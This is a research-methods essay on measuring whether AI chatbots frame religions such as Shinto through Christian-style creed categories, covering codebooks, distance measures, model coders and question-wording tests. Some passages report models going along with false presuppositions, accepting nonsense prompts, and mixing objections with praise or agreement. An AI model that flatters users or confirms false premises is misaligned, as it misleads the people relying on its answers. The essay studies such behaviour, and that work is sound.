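| What ontologies refuse your definition? | Copilot and GPT-3.5 mentioned Indigenous and other non-Western views; Bard and GPT-4 did so only after further questions |

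The chatbots could discuss non-Western ideas but did not use them by default. This resembles Mollema's finding about Akan concepts, and in both cases the models mainly left concepts out. The answer "biological individual" is also not distinctively Western, because schoolchildren in Lagos or Beijing might well give it too. One alternative that Haghighi and colleagues discuss, the human as a symbiosis with gut microbes, comes from modern biology. They present the exercise as a way to raise questions, not as an audit, and all four chatbots are now old.

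Their observation about labels is more relevant to religion. The chatbots listed Western schools individually, rarely under the heading "Western", but often put other philosophies into groups such as "African ontologies". The textbooks that gave Judaism its own chapter and grouped Indigenous traditions together as "primal" were uneven in the same way. Bard also said that Indigenous ontologies often have "animistic or panpsychic elements". Edward Tylor, who defined religion by belief, popularized the term "animism".

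Haghighi and colleagues doubt that more varied training data would solve the problem, because the data already includes varied material that doesn't appear in the model's answers. They also note that people who rate answers during training usually choose from a few that the model has already written. If every candidate describes Shinto through its beliefs, the raters can't reward one that describes it through its shrines. This is a plausible cause of the problem, but the team did not test it.

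Programmers can also build concepts into the software around a model. Haghighi and colleagues examined Generative Agents, a simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model. The software scores events for importance to help determine which memories a character recalls. Its developers expected breakfast to score low and a break-up to score high. Some healers say they became healers because of a dream, but a character could not do so because the software scores only events in waking hours.

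### Missing languages and missing words

One proposed cause is that models learn some languages much better than others. Helm and colleagues (2024) call a built-in preference for certain languages "language modeling bias". As Khanna and Li (2025) explain in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, the criticism is that models are precise in dominant groups' languages but less able to represent concepts that matter to other communities.

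Khanna and Li compared the strength of 7,613 languages among speakers with their presence online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the main platforms that supply training data, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large one. The researchers class 27% of languages, roughly 2,000, as "invisible giants", meaning that they are above the median for strength but below it for online presence. Only a few hundred languages have even one million speakers, so the researchers' claim that these languages have millions can't be right.

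Their example of a missing concept is also a gap in training data for isiZulu, a South African language, rather than a gap in English. If the isiZulu data has no words for dinosaurs or evolution, a model will be less useful for discussing science in isiZulu. Conceptual framing bias would more often involve an isiZulu concept with no English equivalent.

Linguists call it a lexical gap when one language has a single word for a concept and another does not. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that many gaps involve culture-specific concepts that models fail to capture. Multilingual word lists often omit such words or link them to approximate translations. Such a list could put several of Pouillon's Dangaleat verbs under "believe". The paper presents a method for finding likely gaps so that bilingual speakers have fewer words to check, but it does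 not test whether gaps distort descriptions of religion.

Scarce data might explain a poor account of the Dangaleat, but it is a weak explanation for a poor account of Shinto, because Japanese is well represented online and a large model's training data almost certainly included many descriptions of shrine visits.

### Do models think in English?

A model trained on a lot of Japanese text might still process Japanese through English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) calls this the "pivot hypothesis". Much of the evidence comes from a technique called the logit lens. A language model works in layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into a word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to show which word each is closest to producing.

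*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied the technique to four open models writing in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. As Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers before the French ones. Grammatical words such as *du* did not pass through English. In Mandarin, 41% of words passed through English in Aya, which was trained on 23 languages, compared with 55% in Llama, 69% in Mixtral and 71% in Gemma 2, which was trained mainly on English.

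The team also intervened in the models. They subtracted a model's internal state for one idea, such as hate, from its state for another, such as love, to get a "steering vector". Adding this vector while the model writes pushes the text towards love:

new state = old state + *γ* × (state for love − state for hate)

where *γ* sets the strength of the push. Vectors made from English sentences generally steered the other languages better than vectors made from those languages themselves. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone, because it shows an effect on what the models wrote.

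Researchers disagree about how to interpret such findings. Schut and colleagues cite a study by Wendler and colleagues as evidence for a language-neutral space, while *LinguaMap* (2026) cites the same study as confirmation that models reason through English. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes research in which models developed shared representations largely regardless of the mix of languages in training. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) traces how shared spaces form during training, though mainly in one small model on a simple task. These positions may be compatible, since a shared space could still be closer to English than to other languages. English also influences the text models produce. *I play of the cello* (2026) cites findings that models overuse English-like vocabulary and syntax when they write in other languages.

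*Double Trouble* (2026) gives the best causal evidence that training languages affect concepts. The study compared models trained only on English with matched models trained on English and a second language, looking at where each placed English concepts such as "wedding dress" on various contrasts of meaning. Across 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only models by more than the English-only models differed from one another. So other languages also influence models' English concepts, which is easy to miss when the focus is on English dominance.

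So far, this research provides little evidence about religion. Translating *kami* into "god" as an intermediate step might distort the concept, even though passing through the English word "water" does no harm to a French sentence about a lake. The logit lens would be unreliable evidence of such distortion, because it has to report an existing word even when none fits. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to make a model reason in a chosen language by starting its reasoning with a translated phrase. Researchers could use this method to compare a model's answers about Shinto when it reasons in English and in Japanese.

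Even a large difference between the two would not show that English itself brings in Christian concepts. The shrine answer is in ordinary English, and a model reasoning in Japanese could take the outline of founder, scripture and doctrine from Japanese textbooks about *shūkyō*.

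## How can the categories in a model's answers be counted?

To find out whether a model describes religions in creed-centred terms, a tester has to let it write freely and then count the categories in its answers. Researchers who study news coverage call this kind of counting content analysis. For descriptions of religions, it would have four steps:

1. Ask the model open questions about several traditions, many times each, and keep the whole answers.
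2. Split every answer into short statements.
3. Sort the statements with a codebook, a set of written rules that different readers can apply in the same way.
4. Compare the share of statements in each category with a reference profile, which is the mix of categories in accounts of the same tradition by insiders or specialists.

Studies of news, politics and translation give a fair idea of where such a count would go wrong.

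### Splitting answers into statements

Each question needs a new conversation, because a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. The length limit should also be the same for every tradition, since a 50-word answer has room for little more than a definition.

A statement is the smallest piece of an answer that could be true or false by itself. One sentence in the belief answer contains three statements: that followers of Shinto believe in kami, that kami are gods or spirits present in nature and in ancestors, and that Amaterasu is the chief kami.

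Such small units have drawbacks. *Clash of the models* (2026), which compares programs for detecting frames in news, used paragraphs because single sentences were too short to show a frame and whole articles contained several. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) found that readers agreed more about which frames an article contained than about which sentences carried them. For whole articles, their agreement on each frame averaged 0.58 in English and 0.69 in German on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

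Coding by paragraph would be too coarse for religion, though. A paragraph about a shrine festival may contain one sentence about the god who made the islands, and a coder who recorded only the main topic would miss that sentence. A reasonable compromise is for coders to read the whole answer before they code its statements. The tester can then repeat the count by paragraph and see whether the conclusion changes.

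Splitting answers into statements also gives lists more weight. A model that names six kami and their powers produces at least six statements about gods, while "Visitors rinse their hands and mouths" counts as only one statement. Counting words as well as statements would show how much this affects the results. Long answers will dominate the total unless the tester calculates the category shares for each answer separately and then averages them.

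### A short codebook

The draft below has four codes. Each comes with a borderline case, because coders disagree mostly about those.

| Code | What it covers | Borderline case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | What a tradition teaches or its members hold to be true, including the nature of gods and the texts that set this out | "The congregation recites the creed on Sundays." | Practice, because it reports an act. A statement of what the creed says would be doctrine. |
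| Practice | Rites, prayers, offerings, festivals and ritual washing | "Visitors rinse their hands because impurity offends the kami." | Split it. The rinsing is practice, and the reason is doctrine. |
| Descent and place | Belonging through family, people or neighbourhood, and ties to particular sites | "Households near the shrine take turns to run its festival." | Descent and place, because the point is who takes part. |
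| Conduct | How people should live and treat others outside rites | "Muslims who can afford it give part of their wealth to the poor each year." | Conduct, because the gift supports other people. |

Some statements, such as dates, numbers of followers and "Shinto has no founder", fit none of these categories. Coders can put them under "other". The tester leaves them out when calculating each category's share but reports how many there were.

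The belief answer splits into seven statements. Five are doctrine, and the two coded as "other" say that Shinto is the traditional religion of Japan and that it has no founder. The shrine answer also has seven statements. Five are practice, the statement that Shinto centres on the local shrine is descent and place, and the opening remark about life in Japan is "other". A second coder might reasonably code the statement about neighbours carrying the kami through the streets as descent and place instead of practice.

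This codebook is not neutral, because doctrine, practice and conduct closely resemble the creed, cult and code of Christian catechisms, with a fourth code for matters that the world religions template leaves out. The ruling on Muslim almsgiving also overrides a distinction that Muslims draw, since Islamic law classes the annual alms with prayer and fasting as acts of worship. The ruling is stated openly and applies to every tradition, so it does not count as biased under the working standard, but it may still be wrong. A tester could recode the almsgiving statements as practice and see whether the result for Islam changes.

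Clear rulings help coders agree. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students independently code texts from 14 political science studies. On one task, deciding whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, their agreement was only about 0.27. It rose to 0.64 after the team added clearer definitions, rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases.

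#### Finding the codes in the texts

A tester could read a sample of answers and reference texts to find the categories, instead of starting with four codes. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) took this approach to American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two coders read 100 articles and settled on seven frames, including sexual stigma, failures of public health and relations between countries.

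The team also had a language model derive a codebook from 100 articles. Its eleven frames corresponded well to five of the coders' seven. But when the same model coded articles with each codebook, the results differed, even though some of the frames looked equivalent. For example, the model's "global health cooperation" was about obstacles to health care around the world, while the coders' "global relations" also covered calls to put national interests first.

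Researchers have another reason not to let a model write the codebook for answers about religion. If models favour an outline of founder, scripture and beliefs, the codebook may use the same headings, and every answer will then seem to fit them.

Human coders also have expectations, and Kunjar and colleagues mention the risk of "coder frames", which come from the coder's first impressions rather than the text. A tester who suspects that models are creed-centred may classify every ambiguous statement as doctrine. Mixing model answers with reference texts and hiding which is which would reduce that risk.

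### From shares to a distance

A simple way to compare two profiles is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares:

distance(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × Σ |*p* − *q*|

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of one category in profiles *P* and *Q*, and the sum runs over all the categories. The distance is 0 when the profiles are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. A distance of 0.30 means that 30% of the statements in one profile would have to change category to match the other.

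The table gives an invented example. No one has measured any of these shares.

| Profile (invented) | Doctrine | Practice | Descent and place | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinto, reference | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Shinto, model | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Evangelical Protestantism, reference | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Evangelical Protestantism, model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

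For Shinto, the differences between model and reference are 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 and 0. They add up to 0.60, and the distance is half that, 0.30. For Evangelical Protestantism, the differences are 0, 0.05, 0 and 0.05, so the distance is 0.05. The model describes Evangelical Protestantism much as its own members or specialists do, but its description of Shinto is quite different from theirs.

The reference profiles for Shinto and Evangelical Protestantism are 0.55 apart, but the model's answers about them are only 0.20 apart, so little more than a third of the difference remains. This suggests that the model uses one template for both. The template also seems to fit Protestantism better, because the model's account of Shinto is closer to the Evangelical reference (0.25) than to the Shinto one (0.30).

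Two traditions are not enough to show where such a template came from, because an encyclopedia's standard outline could have the same effect as a Christian one. Adding Judaism, Yoruba religion, and Catholicism as parishioners live it would help. If the answers about Catholicism also gave too much space to doctrine, the encyclopedia's outline would be a better explanation than Christianity in general.

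Models with different errors can also be the same distance from a reference. A model with shares of 0.10, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.40 would be 0.30 from the Shinto reference too, but its error would be replacing ritual with moral teaching. Testers should therefore publish the shares along with the distance.

#### Chance and doubtful statements

Small samples exaggerate the distance. If a model's statements about Shinto were random draws from the reference profile, the true distance would be zero, but the measured distance would still average about 0.14 with 20 statements, 0.06 with 100 and 0.03 with 500. In the invented example, if each distance came from 100 statements, chance alone could easily explain the 0.05 for Evangelical Protestantism but would be very unlikely to produce the 0.30 for Shinto.

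Real answers vary more than this, because a model that begins with the gods will probably keep discussing them for several sentences. The tester should therefore estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole answers instead of separate statements. Single answers are hardly worth measuring. The belief answer scores 0.90 against the invented Shinto reference and the shrine answer scores 0.38, but the shrine answer has only six statements that count and could never match a mixed profile closely.

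When careful coders disagree about how to classify some statements, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. The lower end counts every ambiguous statement as outside the category, and the upper end counts every one as inside it. Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 statements about Shinto are clearly doctrine and another 15 could be. The share of doctrine is then between 0.30 and 0.45. If the same method puts the reference between 0.05 and 0.20, the ranges do not overlap, and the finding that the model overstates doctrine holds however the ambiguous statements are classified. If the ranges overlapped, the tester would have to improve the codebook or acknowledge that the result was unclear.

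### What the shares miss

Two answers can have the same share of statements in each category and still give readers different ideas of a tradition, because the order differs. One might open with Amaterasu and mention the shrine at the end, while the other does the reverse. Recording the code of the first statement in each answer, skipping any coded "other", would capture this difference. If 90% of a model's answers about Shinto began with doctrine and only 20% of the reference texts did, that would be good evidence of a creed-centred outline, even if the overall shares matched.

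Splitting an answer into statements also loses the links between them. "Followers express these beliefs by visiting shrines" contains a statement about practice, and a model could raise its practice share by adding many sentences like it while still treating practice as an expression of belief. Wherever an answer explains one thing by another, coders can separately record which explains which. If an answer always derives rites from beliefs, this record will show doctrine explaining practice every time. Statements about what a tradition lacks, such as a founder, are also worth counting separately.

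#### Which terms stay untranslated

How a model treats a tradition's own vocabulary is another signal. Translators have long classified the ways to handle a word with no equivalent in the reader's culture. *XCR-Bench* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve strategies from Peter Newmark's *A Textbook of Translation* (1988). The table applies six of them to "kami".

| Strategy | Possible wording in an English answer |
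|---|---|
| Transference: keep the term | "Visitors greet the kami." |
| Cultural equivalent: substitute a familiar term | "Visitors pray to the gods." |
| Neutralisation: describe it in neutral words | "Visitors greet the powers that the shrine honours." |
| Classifier: add a general category | "Visitors greet the kami spirits." |
| Couplet: combine two strategies | "Visitors greet the kami, or gods." |
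| Deletion: leave it out | "Visitors bow and clap." |

A tester could count how often a model uses each strategy for handling terms from each tradition. Keeping every original term isn't always better, because a paragraph full of unexplained Japanese would be useless to most readers. It matters more which word is used to explain the other. Writers rarely use "kami" to explain the Greek gods, but in "kami, or gods" the familiar word explains the unfamiliar one, and readers will probably apply their existing idea of a god to it.

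Some of this imbalance is inevitable in English, because most readers know the word "god" and few know "kami". A fairer comparison would use Christian terms that many readers don't know. For example, a model might describe the Eucharist plainly, as a ritual meal of bread and wine, but use another tradition's term to explain *norito*, the formal words that a priest addresses to the kami, as "Shinto liturgy". Counting how often each kind of explanation occurs would help test for uneven application, the second condition of the working standard.

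XCR-Bench itself tests models on 1,098 "culture-specific items", mostly British and American, in realistic sentences. Eight models had to find the item in a sentence, guess it when it was hidden, and adapt it for Chinese, Arab or Bengali readers. When the scoring required an exact match, all eight did better at finding the items than at guessing them. Kabir and colleagues conclude the opposite, but that holds only for their lenient scores, which measure similarity of spelling for one task and similarity of meaning for the other.

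Even so, their exact-match scores for finding items were only 45% to 59%, and that was for familiar Western customs. A tester who wants to count Japanese terms should therefore give the software a list rather than rely on a model to notice them.

The strategies are more useful here than the benchmark's scores, because the best answer by the benchmark's standard is sometimes one that a test of conceptual framing should penalise. For example, one sentence in the adaptation task is about decorating a house for Halloween. The reference answers replace Halloween with the Lantern Festival for Chinese readers, Eid or Ramadan for Arab readers, Durga Puja for West Bengal and Eid al-Fitr for Bangladesh. This may be sensible when localising a story, but an encyclopedia that explained Eid as the Muslim version of Halloween would be badly wrong.

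Substituting a local reference also means choosing between groups within the culture. Some models adapted better to West Bengal than to Bangladesh, and often used the Hindu *puja* rather than the Muslim Eid as a Bengali counterpart of Christmas or Halloween, although most Bengali speakers are Muslim.

### Language models as coders

A test with ten traditions, 50 answers per tradition and 20 statements per answer would produce 10,000 statements, so a tester would want a language model to categorize most of them. The evidence on whether models can do this is encouraging, with some important exceptions.

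Raw percentages of agreement are a poor guide. If two coders each marked a random 10% of statements as conduct, they would agree on 82% of the statements, mostly because both had left them unmarked. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The two random coders would score 0. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, makes a similar correction.

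Nakamura and colleagues compared their three students with 13 models, all using the same codebooks. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their agreement averaged 0.61, and agreement between the students and each model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' agreement averaged 0.28, and those models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. People and models also had trouble with the same texts. The team concludes that a model that disagrees with a human coder is not necessarily wrong.

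The two results are largely consistent, although the mpox study seems less favourable to models. Its human coders had a kappa of 0.57 on their first attempt and 0.84 after discussing their differences. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.63 against the final human labels, and two open-weight models reached about 0.5. The best model thus did about as well as the coders did before discussion. Nakamura's students never discussed their cases, so their agreement also shows how well people agree when working alone. Kunjar and colleagues gave a model human feedback, but that did not produce the improvement that discussion had produced among the coders.

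In other studies, agreement between models and human coders varies with the task. *How Diplomacy Reshapes Online Discourse* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.79 between a model and agreed human labels on 500 Reddit posts, with most errors in posts that contained several frames. In *Institutional Floors and Partisan Lenses* (2026), a study of posts about political violence, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with a human coder was only 0.45 in French and 0.39 in English. The human coder tended to classify a post by the violent act, while the model tended to classify it by the wider issues the violence raised.

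A similar habit would be a serious problem with religion. Given "Parents bring a new baby to the shrine", a model might code a belief that it infers from the visit. It would then overcount doctrine in both the reference texts and the answers, which could shrink the measured distance between them and hide the answers' own focus on doctrine.

#### Does the model follow the codebook?

*Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that a model may ignore a codebook's definitions and rely on its own idea of a concept. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, 2026) tested this with four open models and a codebook for political events. Fuller guidance raised the macro-F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy and gives each category equal weight, from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.633. But the models did badly when the names were attached to different definitions, which suggests they still relied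 partly on the names.

He also reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing their wording, and 21.2% of the codes changed. If the same share of codes changed for religion, all in the same direction, a profile would shift by 0.21, about the distance between the model's two traditions in the invented example.

The examples in a prompt can mislead a model too. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) describes a case in which a Mistral model gave a sentence from a British party manifesto the same incorrect label as the most similar example. If every example of doctrine in a codebook came from Christianity, a model might apply the doctrine code too often to Christian statements and too rarely to others.

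Running the same prompt again will not reveal these faults. In *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026), a model coded foreign news stories with almost perfect consistency over repeated passes (0.956). When the researchers reworded the prompt, agreement with the original coding fell to 0.406.

Testers can guard against these problems with moderate effort. They can use several models, shuffle the codebook, reword the instructions, and replace labels such as "doctrine" with "Code A" so that the model has to rely on the definition. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people code a random sample themselves and then look at the statements on which the models disagree. However, models that tend to make the same mistakes will agree with each other, so of these checks, only the random sample is likely to reveal those mistakes.

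### Separating content from style

Some of the closest precedents come from research on political bias. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Yejin Bang and colleagues scored the content of models' writing on issues such as climate change separately from its style, or how positive or negative the wording was. By scoring content and style separately, a developer could see that making the belief answer warmer had not changed its categories.

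The content scores would be harder to transfer to answers about Shinto, because political researchers can usually place a text between two sides. Yoo and Shin's *Fair or Framed?* analysed 10,850 news articles written by seven models and found a persistent left-leaning bias. Neutral articles were rare even when the models received balanced opinions. Shinto is not one end of a similar scale. An answer about it could be too doctrinal, too moralistic or too focused on national identity, and correcting one of these faults might make another worse.

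*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) offers a precedent for the reference profile. One of its four measures compares the language of AI systems with that of Republican and Democratic legislators in the United States. This has the advantage of using real people as the standard, but comparing wording can miss how an answer is organized. When Claude 2 adapted its Catholic prayer into a Jewish one, it used Jewish vocabulary but kept the original arrangement, so a program that compared only words might have scored the result as a success.

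Embeddings, the lists of numbers that the study of metaphors used to measure distances in meaning, need no codebook. A tester could embed model answers and reference texts and see which lie close together. But the distance reflects everything about a text, including its subject, vocabulary and style. Two passages may be close simply because both are about Shinto, even if one lists gods and the other describes a festival. Replacing terms such as "Amaterasu" and "kami" with placeholders would help a little.

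Embeddings are probably better for exploring a collection than for measuring it. Kunjar and colleagues used a program that groups articles by their embeddings and lists the typical words of each group. The groups overlapped with four of the seven frames that the coders had found, but people still had to interpret the word lists. A program like this might find a category in descriptions of religion that the codebook lacks, such as food or purity.

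### An ontology made of beliefs

*Ontology of Belief Diversity* (Fischella, van Liemt and Zhang, 2024) presents a "pragmatic ontology of belief systems", an organised set of categories for religion, designed for use in AI. The Google team revised it repeatedly after discussions with people of different faiths. An early version classified traditions partly by their number of gods, but this worked badly for Hinduism and Buddhism, which include everything from many gods to none. People also objected to the category labels "Dharma" and "Religion" in a later version.

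The final version groups traditions by whether their members justify their beliefs through perception, introspection or testimony. It places Hinduism under introspection because Hindu texts often leave the final judgment to the individual.

These three categories could serve as extra codes for single statements. "The *Kojiki* relates that the gods made the islands" would be coded as an appeal to testimony, and "She felt the kami's presence at the waterfall" as an appeal to perception. The codes would make it easy to spot a model that supported every claim about every tradition with a text. The repeated consultation is also a good example for anyone revising a codebook.

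The ontology is much less suitable for classifying whole traditions. It treats each one as a set of beliefs with a justification, so it assumes what a test of creed-centred description has to measure. The team also rejects geography, race and historical origin as grounds for grouping beliefs, because it regards them as merely correlated with belief and, understandably, wants to avoid offensive labels. That rule would leave no room for the code "descent and place", which covers much of what matters at a neighbourhood shrine. The ontology lists "Indigenous" as a single entry under introspection, although on Pouillon's account the Dangaleat know the margai from experience.

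Fischella and colleagues asked two groups of ten people to assign 120 religious terms to the ontology. Both groups agreed more often on the three broad categories than on particular religions. That is weak support for the categories, because people nearly always agree more when they have fewer options.

The team then used the ontology to test a Google language model for unequal treatment. They asked the model questions about each belief and scored the sentiment of its answers. For the question "What makes you a strong believer in {Belief}?", the answer for Shinto scored −0.02, one of the lowest scores, while the answer for Tenrikyo, a Japanese religion with a founder and scriptures, scored 0.16, one of the highest. The scores are too few to prove much, but the question suits Tenrikyo far better than Shinto, because many of the people who visit a shrine at New Year would have trouble answering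 it.

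## How can a test tell the model's default from the wording of the question?

"What do Jains believe?" is a poor test of whether a model is creed-centred, because it asks for beliefs. A model that replies with the eternal soul and karma has answered the question. Asked "What do Jains do?", the same model might have described fasting, temple worship and the yearly custom of asking one another's forgiveness. Coders would find a high share of doctrine in the first reply, but they couldn't tell from it whether the doctrine came from the model's default or the question's wording.

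A tester can separate the model's default from the effect of the wording by changing one feature of the question at a time, as in the four comparisons below. Nobody appears to have published any of these comparisons for descriptions of religion, but experiments on other subjects show what results they might give and how those results might mislead.

### Change the verb

The simplest comparison puts four questions to a model, many times each and always in a new conversation:

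- "What do Jains believe?"
- "What do Jains do?"
- "What does belonging to a Jain community involve?"
- "Tell me about the Jains."

The open prompt "Tell me about the Jains" comes closest to asking for the model's default answer. If that default centres on creed, the answers should resemble those to the "believe" question. In an invented example, doctrine makes up 80% of the statements in the "believe" answers, 25% in the "do" answers and 65% in the open answers, which puts the open answers nearly three-quarters of the way from "do" to "believe".

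That lean isn't necessarily a bias. Jain teachers describe the path to liberation as right faith, right knowledge and right conduct, and they have written a great deal of doctrine, so the tester still needs a reference profile. The lean may also come from genre, because "Tell me about" invites something like an encyclopedia entry, and encyclopedias often open with teachings. The tester could add "A Jain family has moved in next door" to the question and see whether the outline changes.

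A test might not be able to separate the model's default from the question's wording if religion resembles the subjects covered in *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark turns 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and household robotics into 54,756 questions, keeping the facts of each case the same while the wording favours a right or a wrong answer. In one case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to file against. Legal experts class this as a question about courts, but a misleading version asks whether it is a consumer question.

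On neutral multiple-choice questions, nine open-weight models were right 55% to 62% of the time. Wording that favoured the right answer raised this to between 70% and 90%. When the question named a wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 28% to 61%. When a neutral question came with a misleading reason, accuracy was 67% to 85%, higher than for the neutral question alone, perhaps because the reason repeated a useful detail of the case. The wording of the question mattered much more than the background supplied with it, so adding a sentence of background may do little to offset a word like "believe" in the question.

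Each case in the benchmark had more than 50 yes-or-no versions, and the models' average accuracy was only 52% to 61%, not far above guessing. This makes it less alarming that no model answered every version of even one case correctly. In law, finance and medicine, Kim and colleagues tested only open-weight models and allowed no written reasoning.

For religion, the neutral baseline is the most useful part of the design. A model ought to answer a "believe" question and a "do" question differently, so a changed answer isn't necessarily an error. The evidence of the model's default is which of those two answers its answer to the neutral question resembles.

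### Changes too small to count

Some changes in a model's answers have nothing to do with categories. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion-survey questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the human answers from 15 countries. A researcher who matched a model to a national culture could have got a different result by reversing the options.

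They also revisited a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The model showed preferences when forced to choose between countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. Asking "Which matters more to Jains, belief or practice?" could create a ranking in the same way.

Even when the model writes freely instead of choosing from answer options, the length limit, the layout and the role assigned to it can affect the answer. The tester should therefore vary these first and record how much the category shares change. If asking for 250 words instead of 200 changes the share of doctrine by 0.08, a difference of 0.10 between prompts that use different verbs means little, but a difference of 0.40 is hard to dismiss.

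Khan and colleagues recommend registering experiments in advance, as many social scientists do. A tester would publish the prompts, codebook and predictions before collecting any answers. This matters because, with a dozen traditions, several models and four comparisons, some result will look creed-centred by chance.

### Presuppose something that does not fit

The question "How do Shinto followers attain salvation?" presupposes that Shinto offers salvation. Visitors to a shrine more often pray for a safe birth or for success in exams or business. A model that relies on a Christian outline might reply that salvation comes through purity and sincere faith in the kami. A better answer would explain that salvation is not a central idea for most shrine visitors and describe what they seek instead.

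Researchers have tested models on false presuppositions for several years, though mostly on matters of fact. Two benchmarks from 2023, CREPE and (QA)², used real questions from a Reddit forum and a search engine. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that newer models easily handle simple false premises that earlier ones failed on, so its questions require a model to connect several facts to find the error. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examines whether the words that carry the presupposition make a difference, which is a reason to try "the Shinto path to salvation" as well.

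*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each phrased in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Models that reasoned before answering still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. For the demands, the rate was 37% to 70%. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only about 2 to 11 points and made the models less likely to give a neutral answer.

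Training seems to make a large difference. BullshitBench tests models with questions that sound technical but make no sense. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted such prompts at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when new Claude models began to object to more than 70% of them. On a later version with 100 questions and over 80 models, the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series were far ahead of other companies' models, according to Arena, a platform that compares AI models.

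Answers to the salvation question are harder to grade than answers to a nonsense question, because the concept of salvation partly applies to Shinto. Konkokyo, which the Japanese state once classed as a Shinto sect, includes the idea of people being saved, so it would also be wrong to answer that nobody in Shinto seeks salvation.

#### What counts as an objection

A judge prompt in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) scores an answer 1 if it corrects, rejects or suitably reframes a false presupposition, even implicitly, and 0 if it continues as if the presupposition were true. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) uses a finer scheme that labels individual phrases. The wordings below are invented.

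| Kind of phrase | Possible wording in an answer about Shinto |
|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "Shinto has no general doctrine of salvation." |
| Indirect pushback | "Salvation may not be the most helpful word here." |
| Praise | "That is a profound question." |
| Confirmation | "Followers attain salvation by purifying themselves." |

One answer can contain all four. When seven models received requests for information that included a false statement, they objected in 65% of their answers, but 29% of all answers mixed objection with praise or agreement. An experiment with 300 people suggested that these mixed answers may fail to correct a misconception. An answer about Shinto could therefore get a 1 from the judge and still leave its reader believing that Shinto offers a path to salvation.

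A model that doesn't object to a loaded question might be going along with the user rather than relying on a Christian outline. The tester can check by asking directly, "Does Shinto have a doctrine of salvation?" *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) compares direct and loaded questions about politics in this way. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that most models objected more when asked to verify a statement than when asked for reading material about it. If a model answers "not in general" to the direct question but explains how to attain Shinto salvation when asked the loaded one, it has the knowledge but fails to apply it.

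A model could also do well by objecting to everything. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods which catch more false presuppositions tend to reject more true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash checked presuppositions about cancer without consulting sources, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. In a sample of 100 real chatbot questions, about 13 contained a false presupposition. Wang and colleagues therefore weighted the two kinds of question like this:

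expected score = 0.13 × score on false presuppositions + 0.87 × score on true ones

On this measure, simply answering the question beat every special method. A test on religion also needs questions whose concepts fit the religion, such as "How do Baptists attain salvation?" and "How do shrine visitors purify themselves?" If a model challenges those too, its challenge to an ill-fitting question about Shinto doesn't show that it recognized the poor fit.

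An answer can justifiably object to the question and still be creed-centred. For example, the answer "Shinto has no doctrine of salvation; its followers believe instead that kami live in nature" replaces one doctrine with another.

### Turn the lens round

If a model treats Christian categories as the normal ones, it should object more readily when a question applies another tradition's categories to Christianity. A tester could ask "What is Christianity's dharma?" or "How do Baptists restore their ritual purity before entering church?" and compare how often the model objects with how often it objects to questions about salvation in Shinto. The comparison also needs questions whose categories fit the religion they ask about.

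| Category in the question | Objections where it fits | Objections where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Salvation | Baptists: 2% | Shinto: 20% |
| Ritual purity | Shinto: 2% | Baptists: 70% |

A gap of 50 points between the two misfits would be good evidence of uneven application, the second condition of the working standard, but unfamiliar wording might also produce it. English writers have often discussed salvation in other religions but hardly ever Baptists' ritual purity, so the model may be reacting to a rare phrase. Asking rare questions that do fit, such as how a Baptist church heats the water for baptisms, would show whether rarity alone makes the model object.

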